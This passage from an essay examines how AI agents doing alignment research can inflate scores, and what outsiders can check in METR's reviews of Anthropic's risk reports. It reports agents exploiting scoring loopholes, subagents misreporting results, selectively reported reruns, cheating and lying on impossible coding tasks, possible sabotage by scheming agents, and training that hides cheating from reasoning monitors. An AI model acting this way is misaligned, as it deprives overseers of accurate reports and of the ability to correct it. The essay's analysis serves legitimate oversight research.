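Some alignment research gives agents a score to improve. Wen and colleagues (2026) built the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which several agents work in parallel on ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A program scores the agents' methods by how well the strong model performs. A survey of AI research experiments by Kirgis and colleagues notes that Wen's team reported that the agents did better than a limited human baseline.

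A common measure in this field is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model).

If a weak model scores 60% and a strong model trained on correct answers would score 80%, the gap is 20 points. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered 15 of those points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Researchers can calculate this because they chose tasks whose answers they know. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers, so a high PGR is useful only if the method works equally well without them.

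Luck can matter more in such a ratio than in the underlying scores. If the best of ten runs is 0.8 points too high and the gap between the weak and strong models is 20 points, the PGR rises by 0.04. If the gap is 4 points, the same error raises the PGR by 0.2, so a useless method could appear to recover a fifth of the gap.

Agents that optimize for a score can also raise it without doing the intended task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyzed 252 solutions to AI research problems, the best of three attempts for each combination of model and task. Most improvements came from combining known techniques. When agents tried something unusual, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new method that worked. Only three solutions were both new and valid, and none came from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models the study describes as higher-performing.

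Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions, so the counts depend on its judgment. The study covers tasks with clear goals and may not apply to more open-ended research. It still gives a reason to doubt that Carlsmith's easiest category is easy, because a person may have to read the code to find out why the number went up.

### What outsiders could check

A developer can read its agents' code and logs, but the public usually can't. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but could not rerun a test or trace a number to a log.

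Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favorably, even if every sentence in the report was true. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

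Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that the company could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR published its next reviews, which covered how much AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

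METR's greater access did not give the public more evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and explain where the removals had affected them. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without access to that evidence, other experts can't check whether they would interpret it differently.

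Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. People outside Anthropic and METR can evaluate little of the work itself in this case, so they have to judge whether METR is competent and independent, much as most people trust a physics textbook because of who wrote and reviewed it.

Anthropic's report also includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude's approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe, because a model with a hidden problem might miss it or have a reason not to mention it. Asking a model to look for mistakes is still sensible, and a specific criticism can be useful whoever makes it.

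### Mistakes and deliberate misreporting

The five misreports by subagents could have been honest mistakes, like many of the false numbers in earlier sections. Kirgis and colleagues write that the subagents hallucinated or misrepresented results, but do not say which misreports were hallucinations.

InnovationEval provides better evidence of knowing misconduct. The records show that both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores but continued anyway. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior, and they note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The evidence supports calling this selective reporting with apparent awareness, but not a plan to deceive Epoch.

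Agents have produced plainer falsehoods when tested on impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. An agent has no honest way to succeed at these tasks, so the rates in ordinary research are probably much lower. But safety research may contain tasks that nobody recognizes as impossible, such as having to show that a model is safe when it is not.

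The most serious possibility is that a scheming agent sabotages safety research by falsifying it or deliberately doing it badly. None of the experiments described here found an agent doing this, but they were not designed to rule it out, and an agent that hid its sabotage well might leave no evidence.

The choice of checks depends on whether errors are accidental or deliberate. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer who can find innocent bugs in an employee's code, but not bugs the employee is trying to hide. The employer's review is good enough only if there is also reason to believe the employee is honest. Similarly, a coordinating agent that catches careless subagents might miss one that had planned for its checks, especially if both ran on the same model and shared the same aim.

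The agents' written reasoning is currently some of the best evidence of what they knew, although a model's stated reasons need not match the process that produced its answer. Developers can make this evidence less reliable by training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, such training hid the model's cheating without removing it. An agent trained this way might still rerun an experiment to get a lucky score, but it would be less likely to write down why.
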